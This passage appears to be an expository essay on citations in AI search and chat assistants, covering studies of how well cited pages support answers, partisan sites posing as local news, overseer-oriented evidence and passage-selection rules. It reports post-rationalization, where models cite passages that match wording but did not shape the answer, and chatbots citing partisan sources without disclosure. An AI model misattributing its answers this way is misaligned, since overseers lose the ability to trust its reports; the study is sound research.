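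A genuine quotation can still mislead. Suppose P3, the regulator's review, contained the sentence "Early trials suggested that supplement S lowers blood pressure" and then explained that later trials found no effect. Quoted alone, the first sentence would seem to support the wrong answer.

Later researchers built tests in which a model must cite a passage for each sentence it writes, and used other models to judge whether the passage implies the sentence. Commercial assistants usually link to a page, so the reader often has to find the relevant lines.

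### Measuring support

One sentence can make several claims. "A trial of 200 people found that supplement S lowers blood pressure and has no side effects" makes at least three, and the cited page might support only two of them. Researchers therefore split an answer into single claims and rewrite each one so it makes sense on its own, for example by replacing "it" with "supplement S". They then compare each claim with the cited text.

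Citation precision and citation recall can summarise the results. Precision is the share of citations that support their statements, and recall is the share of statements with a supporting citation. If an answer has three statements with one citation each and a fourth with none, and two of the citations support their statements, precision is 2/3 and recall is 2/4. Both figures are needed because a system could raise its precision by citing only its safest statements.

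Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026), in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, used a similar method on the AI-written summaries that Google places above its search results. They ran 55,393 trending queries over 40 days in March and April 2026. An overview appeared for 13.7 per cent of all queries and for 64.7 per cent of those phrased as questions. A language model split the overviews into claims and compared 98,020 of those claims with the cited pages.

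| Verdict | Share of claims |
|---|---|
| The cited pages directly support the claim | 84.6% |
| The cited pages support it in broader or vaguer terms | 4.4% |
| The cited pages conflict with one another | 1.4% |
| A cited page contradicts the claim | 2.7% |
| The cited pages don't address the claim | 7.0% |

The researchers counted the last three groups, 11.0 per cent of claims after rounding, as unsupported. Of all claims, 4.1 per cent conflicted with the cited pages and 7.0 per cent were absent from them. One overview stated that the Artemis II mission orbits the Moon, but according to a cited page, the spacecraft would loop around it without entering orbit.

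Unsupported claims seem to cluster in some overviews. Overall, 41.9 per cent of overviews had no unsupported claims. If each claim had an independent 11 per cent chance of being unsupported, only about a quarter of overviews with 12 claims, the median number, would have none (0.89^12 ≈ 0.25). Differences in length account for some of this gap, but 205 overviews had support for fewer than half their claims. So an overseer who finds one unsupported claim has a reason to check the rest of the answer.

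### How far to trust an automatic checker

In this study, human annotators agreed with 98 of the 100 verdicts they reviewed from the checking model, and both errors favoured Google. The claims and pages the model received were weaker than its verdicts. When the model split overviews into claims, it missed about 17 per cent of the facts in a sample that people had checked.

The program also didn't collect text from pages on social media and video sites. If those pages supported every doubtful claim in the overviews that cited them, the share of unsupported claims would fall from 11.0 to about 5.3 per cent. Weather pages had often changed by the time the program read them, so fewer than half the claims in the climate category counted as supported, even though many of the forecasts had probably been accurate when Google gave them.

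Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026) found much weaker support for statements in the same Google product. For *Does the Citation Matter?*, they collected overviews for 3,481 health questions in September 2026 and estimated that the cited pages supported only 56.7 per cent of the cited statements, whereas Xu and colleagues had found support for 94.8 per cent of health claims. In one example, a parent asked whether to call a doctor after a child bumped their head. The overview included advice to keep the child awake, which was not in any of the cited pages.

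Much of the gap may come from how the studies matched claims to pages. Xu and colleagues accepted a claim if any page cited in the overview supported it, while Agnoli and colleagues checked only the pages cited for that claim. A claim that linked to the wrong page but was supported by another cited page would therefore pass in the first study and fail in the second. The stricter rule is closer to what a reader experiences, since few readers will search eight pages for support that should have been at the link.

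The questions also differed. Xu and colleagues had only 74 health overviews, all from trending searches, while Agnoli and colleagues used questions averaging 44 words from a test of medical chatbots. Their checking program was also less accurate. It disagreed with people on 19 of 100 statements, and in 16 of those cases people thought the page did support the statement. The 56.7 per cent estimate corrects for such errors, but only roughly, because the correction is based on just 100 statements.

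Measures of support can also miss statements without citations. In the health study, 20.8 per cent of all statements were factual claims with no citation, and 327 overviews cited nothing. Overviews gave readers no citations to check for 17.6 per cent of the high-risk questions, where a mistake could do the most harm, compared with 6.4 per cent of the low-risk ones.

### Accurate citations to poor sources

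Support and source quality can vary independently. Xu and colleagues scored sources from 0 to 1 using published ratings of news domains, and found a correlation of only about 0.045 between source quality and support. This is plausible because a model can summarise a bad page as accurately as a good one.

An overseer has to check both whether Google's sources are reliable and whether they support its claims, because Google could improve one without improving the other. If 80 per cent of claims came from reliable sources, 89 per cent were supported and the two were independent, only 71 per cent of claims would meet both standards.

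The correlation is limited evidence because the ratings covered only 60.5 per cent of the cited pages, and because it comes from existing overviews and doesn't test what happens when Google changes their sources. But the health study supports the same conclusion. Agnoli and colleagues had GPT-4.1 grade the overviews against points that physicians had written, and found that accuracy was unrelated to support. Errors in either measurement could hide a weak relationship, but a high support rate doesn't guarantee a good medical answer.

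The two studies reach different conclusions about whether Google's overviews cite good sources. Xu and colleagues gave the cited pages an average score of 0.73, compared with 0.65 for the ordinary results on the same search page. Agnoli and colleagues found the cited pages worse than the top five ordinary results on four of six credibility criteria, such as whether a page names its authors. This is partly because the studies used different comparison groups. About 41 per cent of the ordinary links in Xu and colleagues' study led to social media, video and similar sites, while Agnoli and colleagues left out video results and looked only at the top five.

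Readers can't easily use the ordinary results to check an overview's sources either, because 29.8 per cent of the domains that the overviews cited were absent from the first page of results for the same query. The missing domains had slightly better ratings than the others (0.76 against 0.72), so absence from the first page doesn't suggest that a source is worse.

### Sites that pose as local news

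Checking a source is harder when its publisher hides its purpose. In September 2026, NewsGuard published an audit of seven chatbots before the US midterm elections. According to Novaknown's *Election Chatbots Cited Partisan News Sites* (2026), 48.2 per cent of the 168 answers cited a partisan site made to look like a local news outlet. Only one answer identified such a site as partisan. In 7.7 per cent of answers, a partisan site was the only source named in the text.

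ChatGPT had the highest rate, at 70.8 per cent, and Grok the lowest, at 29.2 per cent. These percentages are consistent with 24 answers per chatbot, in which case a single answer would change a chatbot's rate by about four points. The prompts involved twelve particular sites, six on each side of politics, so the overall rate is a poor guide to ordinary election questions. NewsGuard also sells a browser extension that displays its source ratings inside chatbots, so it benefits from evidence that people need one. The choice of prompts less easily explains the near-total lack of disclosure.

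Reporters found similar problems in October. Huo (2026) reported for NPR that ChatGPT cited sites posing as local news, while Google's products avoided promoting them (*Websites pretending to be local news are boosting Democratic candidates*). ChatGPT cited the sites in 19 answers, about half of those tested, according to Bot Mutiny's *ChatGPT Cited Sites Posing as Local News, NPR Finds* (2026).

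In one of these answers, ChatGPT named Sean McCann first among the candidates who cared about affordability in a Michigan district, and cited the Kalamazoo Beacon. The site had published 16 stories, all about McCann, and NPR's reporters could not find out who ran it. A reader who opened the link might well have found support for the answer, but would have had to look at the rest of the site to notice anything odd.

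One person can achieve a similar effect. In *Chatbot election answers are dominated by one right-wing dude*, Werdmuller (2026) quotes *Washington Post* tests of how often chatbots cite the Ballot Brief, an AI-built site controlled by one man. Copilot cited it in 75 per cent of election answers and ChatGPT in 22 per cent. Claude at first relied on voter guides from nonprofits, but frequently linked to the Ballot Brief in a second round of tests. An audit of a chatbot's sources can therefore go out of date within one election campaign.

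A chatbot can cite a biased site without accepting its claims. The chatbots in NPR's propaganda test rejected most of the falsehoods, even though some of their sources were state-aligned. But readers need to know who publishes a partisan site to weigh its claims properly.

### Whether the model used its citation

A model might answer the supplement question correctly from stored knowledge, then search the passages for one that agrees and cite P3. The citation would be correct because P3 supports the answer, but it would misrepresent where the answer came from. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) calls this post-rationalization. It defines a citation as faithful only if the system retrieved the passage and the passage both supports the statement and causally affected it.

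An overseer can establish the second condition by reading the passage, but not the third. Wallat and colleagues tested for the third with Command R+, a model trained to give cited answers. They had the model answer a question, copied a short phrase from its answer into a passage it had not cited for that phrase, and ran the model again. If it now cited the altered passage, they took this as a sign that it was matching words instead of reporting where its answer came from.

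The model cited the altered passage in 12 per cent of cases when the passage was chosen at random, 57 per cent when the model had judged it relevant but not cited it, and 55 per cent when the model had already cited it for something else.

Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test on a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, with a control in which they added no phrase. They defined the effect as

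P(model cites the passage | phrase added) − P(model cites the passage | phrase not added)

For passages that the model had retrieved but not cited, the effect was 9 to 15 percentage points on three Wikipedia-based question sets and 3 points on a set based on web pages. In one case, the model correctly named Heath Ledger as the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about Ledger. After the researchers added the words "Heath Ledger plays the" to a summary of an unrelated Batman episode, the model gave the same answer but cited the summary, although the article was still available.

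The control also casts doubt on the earlier figure of 55 per cent. If the model has already cited a passage for another reason, it may well cite it again without any added phrase. When Khan and Bhuyan counted citations anywhere in the answer, the model cited such passages in 79 to 90 per cent of cases with the phrase and in every case without it.

Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge a further weakness in the test. Once the researchers add the phrase, the altered passage does contain some of the answer's words, so a model told to answer from the passages could be following instructions when it cites that one. The results show that citations can easily follow wording, but they are less conclusive about how the model reached its answer.

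Training search agents to give right answers didn't detectably make their citations more faithful. Khan and Bhuyan tested three such agents built from the same model, including Search-R1, and one did slightly worse. The agents could not run their own searches in this test, and the test could have missed an improvement smaller than about seven points. Still, the result is unsurprising, because the reward for a right answer doesn't depend on which passage the agent cites.

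A shopper may not need a faithful citation, because if P3 shows that the supplement doesn't work, P3 is good evidence whether or not the model used it. An auditor has more reason to care whether the model used what it cited. Suppose an assistant answers "yes" and cites P2, and its operator deletes P2 from the collection. If the model relied on P2, the deletion may correct the answer. If it relied on stored knowledge, it will keep answering "yes" and may cite P4, the copy, instead.

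### What the search returned

*From Prompt to Recommendation* (2026) warns that the links under an answer are an incomplete record of what the assistant retrieved. In the donated conversations described earlier, pages that the assistants didn't cite supported some of the claims in their answers.

An overseer could use a log of the queries, results and opened pages to find out why the assistant gave a wrong answer. Suppose the answer didn't cite P3. The remedy would be a better ranking if the search never returned P3, a better agent if the agent saw the title but didn't open the page, and a better judge of evidence if the model read the page but relied on P2 anyway.

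A complete log would show that the agent never searched for the trial number given in P2, but it wouldn't list what the search missed, such as P5, the retraction notice.

### Evidence for the model and evidence for the overseer

A search system trained only to retrieve passages useful to the model isn't rewarded for retrieving passages that only an overseer needs. P3 doesn't help when the model can already answer correctly without it, but an overseer who doesn't know the answer still needs P3 to check the model.

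Conversely, P6, the table of raw results, helps the model but not most shoppers.

| Passage | Usefulness to the model in the earlier example | Use to a lay overseer |
|---|---|---|
| P3, regulator's review | +0.45 | States the answer and comes from a body they can look up |
| P6, table of raw results | +0.30 | Little without an explanation |
| P5, retraction notice | +0.05 | Explains why P2 is wrong, if they know that P2 uses the trial |
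| P2, seller's blog | −0.30 | Shows where the opposite claim comes from |

A designer could measure usefulness to the overseer in much the same way as usefulness to the model:

usefulness to the overseer = P(correct verdict on the answer, with the passage) − P(correct verdict, without it)

The test needs wrong answers as well as right ones. Suppose half the answers are wrong and overseers who see no passage judge 50 per cent of the answers correctly. If an impressive citation makes them accept every answer, they will still judge 50 per cent correctly, so the citation's usefulness is zero. If P3 leads them to accept 95 per cent of the right answers and reject 90 per cent of the wrong ones, they will judge 92.5 per cent correctly, so P3's usefulness is +0.425.

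Passages meant for the overseer don't have to take up room in the model's input or risk distracting it, because the system can give the two readers different passages. It could let the model answer from P6, then find P3 and show it to the shopper. Wallat and colleagues class citations found after the answer as unfaithful by design, and suggest that a model answering from memory should cite itself or leave the citation out. That would be honest but would leave the shopper with nothing to read, whereas labelling P3 "found after the answer was written" would be honest and still let the shopper read it.

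A search for support after the answer has a more serious fault, which is that it can find support for almost anything. Suppose an answer has a 70 per cent chance of being right. The system finds a supporting page for 95 per cent of right answers and 90 per cent of wrong ones. The chance that an answer with a supporting page is right is

(0.70 × 0.95) / (0.70 × 0.95 + 0.30 × 0.90) = 0.71

The overseer has learned almost nothing from the existence of such a page. Searching for the best evidence on both sides and showing that would be more informative, because a wrong answer to the supplement question would then appear beside P3.

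### How often people open citations

All of this assumes that someone reads the evidence, and most users don't. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026) found that people clicked on a cited source in 1 per cent of visits to pages with an AI Overview. They clicked on a search result in 8 per cent of those visits, compared with 15 per cent of visits to pages without an overview. The data come from ordinary browsing, so the two sets of pages may have come from different kinds of queries. But Xu and colleagues cite a randomised experiment in which overviews reduced clicks on ordinary results by 38 per cent.

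Chatbot users check references somewhat more often. In a user study, *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (2026) found that people checked most on ChatGPT, where they hovered over references about 22 per cent of the time and clicked on them about 12 per cent. Users were still highly satisfied with systems whose references were less accurate.

Judging a citation by its appearance could be a mistake. The Star's *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* (2026) describes a study by the company Forum AI in which the answers with the strongest-looking citations were also the most likely to contain buried errors.

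Links can be useful even when few readers click them. If a wrong overview gets a million views and 1 per cent of readers open a source, 10,000 people have a chance to notice the mistake. A journalist or researcher who checks carefully and reports an error can also help everyone else, provided the company acts on the report. This works best for common questions. If an assistant gives one person a wrong answer to an unusual question, that person may be the only one who could catch it.

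### Using a model as the checker

Since people rarely check, another model could do it for them. It could read every cited page, investigate the sources and explain P6 to a shopper, which would remove much of the conflict between the two readers.

The evidence suggests that a model can check whether sources support the claims that cite them. Xu and colleagues used a model to compare nearly 100,000 claims with their sources, far more than a team of people could manage, and it made few errors on the sample that people reviewed. The task is well defined because both the claim and the page are available, and a person can review a sample of the verdicts without knowing the subject.

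Checking whether a claim is true is harder. Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* reports that models judging claims from stored knowledge alone scored roughly 0.1 to 0.3 on macro F1, which weights each possible verdict equally and has a maximum of 1. Reasoning added only 0.06, less than carefully chosen evidence did. Stronger models may now know more, but they still need evidence for recent events and obscure products.

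Explaining P6 to a shopper lies between these two tasks. Suppose the model's explanation includes the fall in blood pressure in each group, 2.1 points with the supplement and 2.0 with the placebo. The shopper can find both numbers in the table and subtract them. But they still rely on the model to choose the right rows and to assess whether the trial was large enough to detect a real effect.

The checker may also make the same mistakes as the model it checks. Suppose an assistant gets 10 per cent of its answers wrong. If the checker catches 80 per cent of the wrong answers, 2 per cent of all answers will be wrong and go unnoticed. If the checker is misled by the same passages as the assistant and catches only 30 per cent, the figure rises to 7 per cent. Such shared errors are a realistic worry, since the seven models in the experiments on distracting passages tended to be misled by the same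 passages.

A different model is therefore not enough if it receives the same evidence. A checker that ranks passages by topic will get P1, P2 and P4, as the assistant did, and will probably approve the wrong answer. The checker needs to run searches that the assistant didn't, such as one for the blog's owner and one for the trial number in P2, which would lead it to the retraction.

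## Choosing a whole set of passages and combining the criteria

A retraction notice is of little use to a reader who hasn't seen the retracted trial. In the supplement example, the retraction notice (P5) adds only 0.05 to the model's accuracy by itself. But if the model already has the seller's blog (P2), which lowers its accuracy to 0.20, adding P5 raises accuracy by 0.40, to 0.60, because the model can match the trial number in the notice to the trial in the blog. A system that scores passages one at a time has to give P5 the same score in both cases.

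### Scoring passages together

The definition of usefulness needs only a small change. The usefulness of passage d to a model that already has a set of passages S is

u(d | S) = Acc(S and d) − Acc(S)

| Passages the model receives | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 0.50 |
| P5, retraction notice | 0.55 |
| P2, seller's blog | 0.20 |
| P2 and P5 | 0.60 |
| P3, regulator's review | 0.95 |

Scored separately, P2 is worth −0.30 and P5 +0.05. Adding these scores would predict an accuracy of 0.25 for the pair, far below the actual 0.60. P2 helps slightly once the model has P5, raising accuracy from 0.55 to 0.60, because the blog shows what the notice is about. The pair is still much worse than P3 alone. A model that has P3 hardly needs P5 to answer correctly, but a person who has read the blog may need P5 to understand the answer.

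In *Beyond Relevance*, Zhang and colleagues note that most methods ignore such effects because it is easier to label and train on one document at a time. Scoring every set is feasible only for tiny collections, since six passages form 63 sets and thirty form more than a billion.

Song and Lee (2026), in *Scoring a Set, Not Summing Passage Scores*, trained models to score whole sets without trying every possible set. They used questions that need several passages and for which people had recorded the required ones. From each required set they made worse versions by adding an irrelevant passage, removing a required one, or replacing a required passage with an irrelevant one. They trained the models to prefer the set with more of the required passages, even if it also had irrelevant ones, and, if two sets tied, to prefer the one with fewer irrelevant passages.

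To find a good set for a new question, the system scores single passages and keeps the best few. It extends each of these by one passage, scores every resulting set as a whole, keeps the best, and repeats. A slower model then re-evaluates the most promising sets of any size. P5 could enter at the second step if P2 survived the first, but only if an ordinary search had already put P5 among the candidates.

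The researchers gave the chosen passages to the model Qwen3-8B and measured how often its answer exactly matched the expected one. These are the results with the better of two first-stage search systems on two of the three sets of questions:

| How the system chose passages | HotpotQA | 2WikiMultihopQA | MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five best, scored separately | 37.7% | 26.8% | 10.7% |
| Ten best, scored separately | 39.0% | 30.1% | 12.2% |
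| Best set (about 3.5 passages on average) | 38.9% | 27.4% | 11.9% |
| Best set plus the five best separate passages | 41.4% | 33.5% | 13.7% |

Scoring passages as a set did about a point better than taking the five best passages scored separately, and it used fewer passages. Combining the two methods helped more. The combination also beat a pairing of two different passage rankers, so the gain didn't come just from combining two rankers. The benefit of scoring sets tended to grow when fewer of the required passages were directly connected to the question, and P5 lacks such a connection. But every required passage in these tests was a step towards a right answer, so the tests don't show whether a set scorer would learn to select a passage that undermines another one.

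*From Ranking to Selection* (2025) describes another method, in which a language model chooses passages in sequence, considering those it has already chosen, and stops when it has enough. It aims for the smallest set that supports an accurate answer, which saves room and leaves out distracting passages. But like a system that searches only until it has sufficient context, this method could stop at P2.

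### Maximal marginal relevance

A simpler method only tries to avoid choosing similar passages. Carbonell and Goldstein (1998), in *The Use of MMR, Diversity-Based Reranking for Reordering Documents and Producing Summaries*, proposed choosing documents one at a time and giving each remaining document D the score

λ × Sim₁(D, query) − (1 − λ) × max Sim₂(D, D′)

Sim₁ measures how similar the document is to the query. Sim₂ measures how similar it is to D′, a document already chosen, and the formula uses the highest Sim₂ across all the chosen documents. The designer sets λ between 0 and 1. At 1 the method gives the usual ranking by similarity to the query, and at 0 it selects only for variety. Carbonell and Goldstein suggested starting a search with λ at about 0.3 to survey a subject, then refining the query and using about 0.7.

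Suppose λ is 0.7, the similarity between P2 and its copy P4 is 0.98, and the similarity between any other two passages is 0.50. The system first takes P1, the encyclopedia article, which is closest to the query. P2 comes second with a score of 0.7 × 0.90 − 0.3 × 0.50, or 0.48. For third place, P4 scores 0.7 × 0.88 − 0.3 × 0.98, or 0.32, while P3 scores 0.7 × 0.80 − 0.3 × 0.50, or 0.41. The system therefore picks P3, so the model now receives the regulator's review instead of a second copy of the seller's claim. This selection requires no information about the sources.

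The method would still not find P5. A designer could lower λ until P5 qualified for being unlike the other passages, but unrelated pages, such as one about gardening, would then qualify too. The method also measures similarity of text, which is a poor guide to whether two passages provide the same evidence. It treats two independent trials reported in similar language as near-copies, but treats a site that rewords the seller's blog as something new. "S lowers blood pressure" and "S does not lower blood pressure" are also similar, so the formula might remove one side of a disagreement.

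Chang and colleagues tested maximal marginal relevance on medical questions, using it to choose 15 passages from 150. They also had a model judge whether each set of passages gave real help in choosing the right answer. This method reduced the share of helpful sets from 30.0 to 26.4 per cent on one group of questions and from 48.7 to 43.1 per cent on the other. Accuracy was about level on the first group and 1.6 points higher on the second. An ordinary reranker with the same 150 candidates raised the share of helpful sets to 44.1 and 56.8 per cent. The passages came from medical textbooks, which probably contain few outright copies, so variety had less to offer than it would on the open web.

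### The cost of counting copies

How much harm a copy does depends on how the reader combines evidence. Suppose a reader has no idea whether supplement S works and starts at 0.5. The reader hasn't heard of the retraction and thinks that P2 is three times as likely to say yes if the supplement works as if it doesn't. P3's verdict is nine times as likely if the supplement doesn't work. If the reader recognises P4 as a copy of P2, then

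odds = 1 × 3 × (1/9) = 1/3, a probability of 0.25

If the reader counts P4 as a second independent source, then

odds = 1 × 3 × 3 × (1/9) = 1, a probability of 0.5

The copy has cancelled everything the reader learnt from the regulator. A second copy would raise the probability to 0.75 and a third to 0.90. Because the ratios multiply, the seller needs few copies even against very strong evidence. If P3's ratio were 81 instead of 9, two more copies would offset the increase.

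The right ratio for P4 depends on what the reader already has:

P(P4 says yes | P2 says yes, S works) / P(P4 says yes | P2 says yes, S doesn't work)

A site that copies everything republishes a claim whether it is true or false, so the likelihood ratio is 1. If the site instead checks claims, keeping all the true ones and rejecting half of the false ones, the ratio is 1/0.5, or 2, and the reader's probability that the claim is true should rise to 0.40. So a republished claim can add evidence if the republisher did some checking.

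Counting copies separately also weakens corrections. A reader who learns from P5 that P2's trial was fabricated should drop the ratio of 3 and end at a probability of 0.10. If the reader counted P4 separately, they may remove only P2's ratio and keep P4's, which leaves the probability at 0.25.

The mistake can also favour the right answer. P3 reviews all the trials, including the one whose raw results are in P6. A reader who counts P6 on top of P3 counts that trial twice and becomes too confident that the supplement doesn't work. Grouping passages by trial instead of by wording would fix both cases, since P2, P4 and P5 all concern one trial and P3 already includes the trial in P6. It would also avoid the opposite error of merging two separate trials because their reports read alike.

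Models need this help, given that repeating one user's statement shifted their preferences by about 30 points in the experiments on conflicting sources.

### Good's theorem

If a reader could handle copies and unreliable sources correctly, there would be little reason to filter what it sees. The statistician I. J. Good proved a version of this in 1967, showing that looking at free evidence before making a decision never lowers the expected utility of a standard Bayesian reasoner. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell 2024) traces earlier forms of the argument to an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey and a 1931 paper by Hosiasson.

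Let e stand for each thing the reader might learn. The theorem compares

value of looking first = sum over e of P(e) × (value of the best act given e)

value of acting now = value of the one act that is best on average over all e

Looking first is at least as good as acting now, because someone who looks first can choose a different act for each e instead of one act for all of them. Ahmed and Salow, in *Don't Look Now*, compare looking first to letting each American state have the tax system that brings it the most income, instead of imposing one system on all fifty.

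Suppose an assistant scores 1 for a right answer about supplement S and 0 for a wrong one, and initially considers yes and no equally likely. Without evidence, it expects to score 0.50. If it first hears the regulator's verdict, which is right 90 per cent of the time, it expects to score 0.90. Even the seller's verdict would improve its expected score. Given the seller's rates from the discussion of reliability, the assistant would give the same answer as the seller and expect to score 0.55.

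Yet P2 lowers the model's accuracy from 0.50 to 0.20. The theorem allows this because it is about the average over everything a reader might find, and even a perfect reasoner can come across a misleading page. A drop in average accuracy is harder to reconcile with the theorem. Chang and colleagues found that ordinary retrieval made all four of their models less accurate on both groups of medical questions. At least one of the theorem's premises must fail for these models, and several are candidates.

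| Premise | Does it hold for a model that reads search results? |
|---|---|
| Looking is free | No. Each passage costs computation and may take the place of a better one |
| The reader updates by Bayes's theorem | No. Repetition and familiar names change answers more than they should |
| The reader then chooses the act with the highest expected utility | Only in part. Models often answer when they should decline |
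| The reader learns exactly one of a set of mutually exclusive possibilities, and knows which | Seldom. The model sees the passages but not how the system chose them |
| Looking doesn't change what each act is worth | Usually. Reading about a trial doesn't alter whether the supplement works |
| The reader has exact probabilities | Doubtful, since a model's confidence can change with the wording of a question |

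Schwarz's *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* gives an example in which looking at the evidence changes what an act is worth. A person choosing between a crime novel and a biography would prefer not to learn who the villain is, because that would spoil the novel. Such cases are rare among factual questions. The last premise matters because the theorem doesn't extend to readers with imprecise beliefs under plausible theories of how they should decide, as *Can free evidence be bad?* shows.

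The fourth premise is the least obvious. Ahmed and Salow illustrate it with a clock that has one hand, sixty positions and no markings, which an observer can read only to within one position. If the hand is at 53, the observer learns only that it is at 52, 53 or 54. Two of those are even, so the observer will think an even number is more likely, although the true number is odd. If the hand is at an even number, the opposite happens. An observer who looks before betting on odd or even will therefore always bet wrongly. The example assumes that the observer doesn't know exactly what they have learnt, because otherwise they could work out that the hand was at the middle position.

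Ahmed and Salow also mention an earlier paper by Geanakoplos, which showed that the theorem can fail for people who take a signal at face value. A language model with search results is closer to this position. Its evidence is that a certain system, given a certain query, returned P2 from millions of passages. If it reasons only from what P2 states, it leaves out the most important part of that evidence.

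Good's theorem therefore supports showing a model more evidence only to the extent that the model reasons well. Designers can improve the model's reasoning or restrict what it sees. As models get better at weighing sources, the case for strict filters gets weaker.

### Selected evidence

Suppose a search system drafts the answer "Supplement S lowers blood pressure", searches with that draft and returns three pages that agree with it. There are enough sellers on the web for this to happen whether or not the supplement works. The likelihood ratio is

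P(three pages say yes | S works) / P(three pages say yes | S doesn't work) = 1/1

A reader who knows how the system searched learns nothing from the pages' agreement and stays at a probability of 0.5. A reader who doesn't know might give each page a likelihood ratio of 3, treat the pages as independent and end at 27/28, or about 0.96. *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure* (2026) calls this kind of conclusion a naive belief, which is what a reader would believe if they assumed that the sender had disclosed every result.

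Economists have long studied readers who depend on interested parties for evidence. Milgrom (2008), in *What the Seller Won't Tell You*, gives the example of a furnace salesman whose chart shows one model having the lowest lifetime cost. The chart may be accurate, but the salesman chose which chart to bring.

In theory, buyers can protect themselves by assuming the worst about any seller who discloses nothing. If sellers can't lie and disclosure costs little, the best of those who stay silent have a reason to disclose. Once they do, the next best have the same reason, and so on until only the worst stay silent. *Is No News (Perceived as) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2015) tested this with 324 people. One player saw a secret number from 1 to 5 and could reveal it or stay silent. The other then guessed the number. The first player earned more if the guess was high, and the second earned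 more if it was accurate.

About 95 per cent of players with a 4 or a 5 revealed their number, but most of those with a 2 stayed silent. Silence was their most profitable choice, because the guessers thought hidden numbers were higher than they were. Over 45 rounds, play reached the theoretical result only when players switched roles at random and learnt the true number after every round. A model that reads search results rarely gets this feedback, since no one tells it what the search left out.

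Retrieving evidence from both sides can also mislead. In *Strategic Disclosure and the Design of Attention*, Cao and Sun (2026) study two advocates who pull a decision in opposite directions, which relates to Milgrom and Roberts's (1986) work on competition among people who hold information. In Cao and Sun's example, one observation in five has the value 9 and the rest have the value 4, so the true average is 5. One advocate shows only 9s and the other only 4s. If the display has equal numbers of each, a reader who averages them gets 6.5, although every observation is genuine.

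Their solution is to fix the weight of each observation in advance and give the two advocates equal opportunities. An advocate who withholds an observation loses that observation's weight and can't transfer it to a better one. One advocate then uses a fifth of its opportunities and the other uses four fifths, and the display has the correct average of 5. The result assumes, among other things, that both advocates draw from the same population and that the reader doesn't correct for selection.

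The problem arises in search whenever a system shows one page for each side. Suppose three of 15 trials of supplement S found a benefit. A model that reads one favourable and one unfavourable trial could reasonably describe the evidence as evenly divided. The system can prevent this by reporting the count, three of 15, beside the two examples. It could also choose trials by a rule that ignores their results, such as taking every trial in a public register. A search system has more freedom than the institution that Cao and Sun describe, because it can fetch published unfavourable results without either advocate's consent.

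### Five ways to combine the criteria

A designer who accepts that topic, usefulness and reliability all matter still needs a rule for choosing passages by them. The table applies five such rules to the supplement example, using the scores from earlier sections. Each rule can choose up to three passages, unless it needs more.

| Rule | What the model receives | Its likely answer | What a lay checker can establish |
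|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability threshold, then usefulness | P3, P6, P5 | No | The regulator's verdict, but not what the retraction has to do with the question |
| Similarity × reliability | P3, P1, P6 | No | The regulator's verdict, but nothing about the blog |
| Weighted sum of similarity and reliability | P3, P1, P6 | No | The same |
| Broad retrieval with source labels | All six | No, if it weighs them well | The disagreement and the reason to reject the blog |
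| Separate sets | Model: P3, P6. Checker: P2, P3, P5 | No | The disagreement and the reason to reject the blog |

Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon tested multiplying similarity by reliability in a real system. The other rows are based on invented scores, so they show how the rules work but not how well the rules would perform.

**A reliability threshold followed by usefulness.** The system drops every source with a reliability score below 0.70, which removes P2 and P4, and ranks the rest by estimated usefulness to the model. Applying the threshold first protects the system against a faulty answer key. If the key wrongly gave "yes" as the answer, ranking by usefulness alone would select P2, P4 and P1. With the threshold, the system would select P1, P5 and P6. That set is poor because it lacks P3, but it doesn't contain the false claim.

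A sharp cut-off can exclude good sources. If a careless rater gave the regulator 0.69, the filter would remove the best passage in the collection, and nobody downstream would know. It would also remove an expert who had no rating. A designer can reduce the damage by setting a low threshold that removes only sources with a record of falsehoods, and by logging what is removed so that an auditor can look for mistakes. But a lower threshold lets through more doubtful pages, which the usefulness criterion then has to exclude.

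**Multiplying similarity by reliability** gives a low score to any passage that is very low on either one, so the system returns neither well-matched sales pages nor regulators' pages on unrelated subjects. A checker gets P3, which is enough to confirm the answer.

The outcome depends on numbers that someone has to make up. In the example, the seller's reliability is 0.30. If it were above about 0.58, P2 would replace P6 in the top three. Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon found that the size of the differences between source types' scores mattered in practice. On four test queries, the share of relevant documents in the top five was 50 per cent without reliability scores. It rose to only 55 per cent when the highest and lowest scores were 0.25 apart, and to 80 per cent when they were 0.65 apart. Increasing the gap to 0.89 made no further difference. This suggests that designers need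 large enough gaps rather than exact values, although four queries can't establish much. Large gaps also don't protect against a source with a false label.

A **weighted sum** with equal weights scores each passage by the average of its similarity and reliability. The three highest scores are P3 (0.88), P1 (0.86) and P6 (0.75), so the model receives the same passages as with multiplication. If the weight on similarity rises above 0.65, P2 replaces P6.

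A sum lets a strength on one criterion make up for a weakness on the other, which is a mistake when both are necessary. A regulator's page about car seats, with a similarity of 0.05 and a reliability of 0.95, would score 0.50, the same as P5, and a large collection contains many such pages. Defenders of the sum can answer that a system would use it only to rerank a shortlist from which an ordinary search had already removed pages about car seats. Within a shortlist, the sum has a practical advantage because designers can add further terms, such as the penalty for repetition in maximal marginal relevance, and fit all the weights to data. The fitted weights will reflect the labels in the data, so a system fitted to judgments of topic will give reliability little weight.

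**Broad retrieval with source labels** passes on everything the system found, labels each passage with its source and date, and leaves the model to weigh them. This comes closest to the policy that Good's theorem supports. It is also the only rule of the five that gives the model both the false claim and the retraction, so the model can explain to a customer who has read the blog why the blog is wrong, and a checker can follow the same reasoning.

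The conclusion then depends on how the model uses the passages. Using the ratios from the discussion of copies, a reader who groups P2 with its copy and accounts for the retraction would put the probability that the supplement works at 0.10. A reader who counts both pages and overlooks the retraction would put it at 0.50, given the same six passages and labels. The evidence on how models treat repetition, and how little they respond to reliability, suggests that they often make mistakes of this kind.

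The best reply is that, before the model reads anything, the system can group passages that rest on the same trial, attach reliability scores from outside the page, and state what it searched for and how many results it left out. Each step repairs one of the premises that failed. But a real collection may hold thousands of passages on blood pressure, so even a broad search has to rank them, and someone still has to choose the ranking rule.

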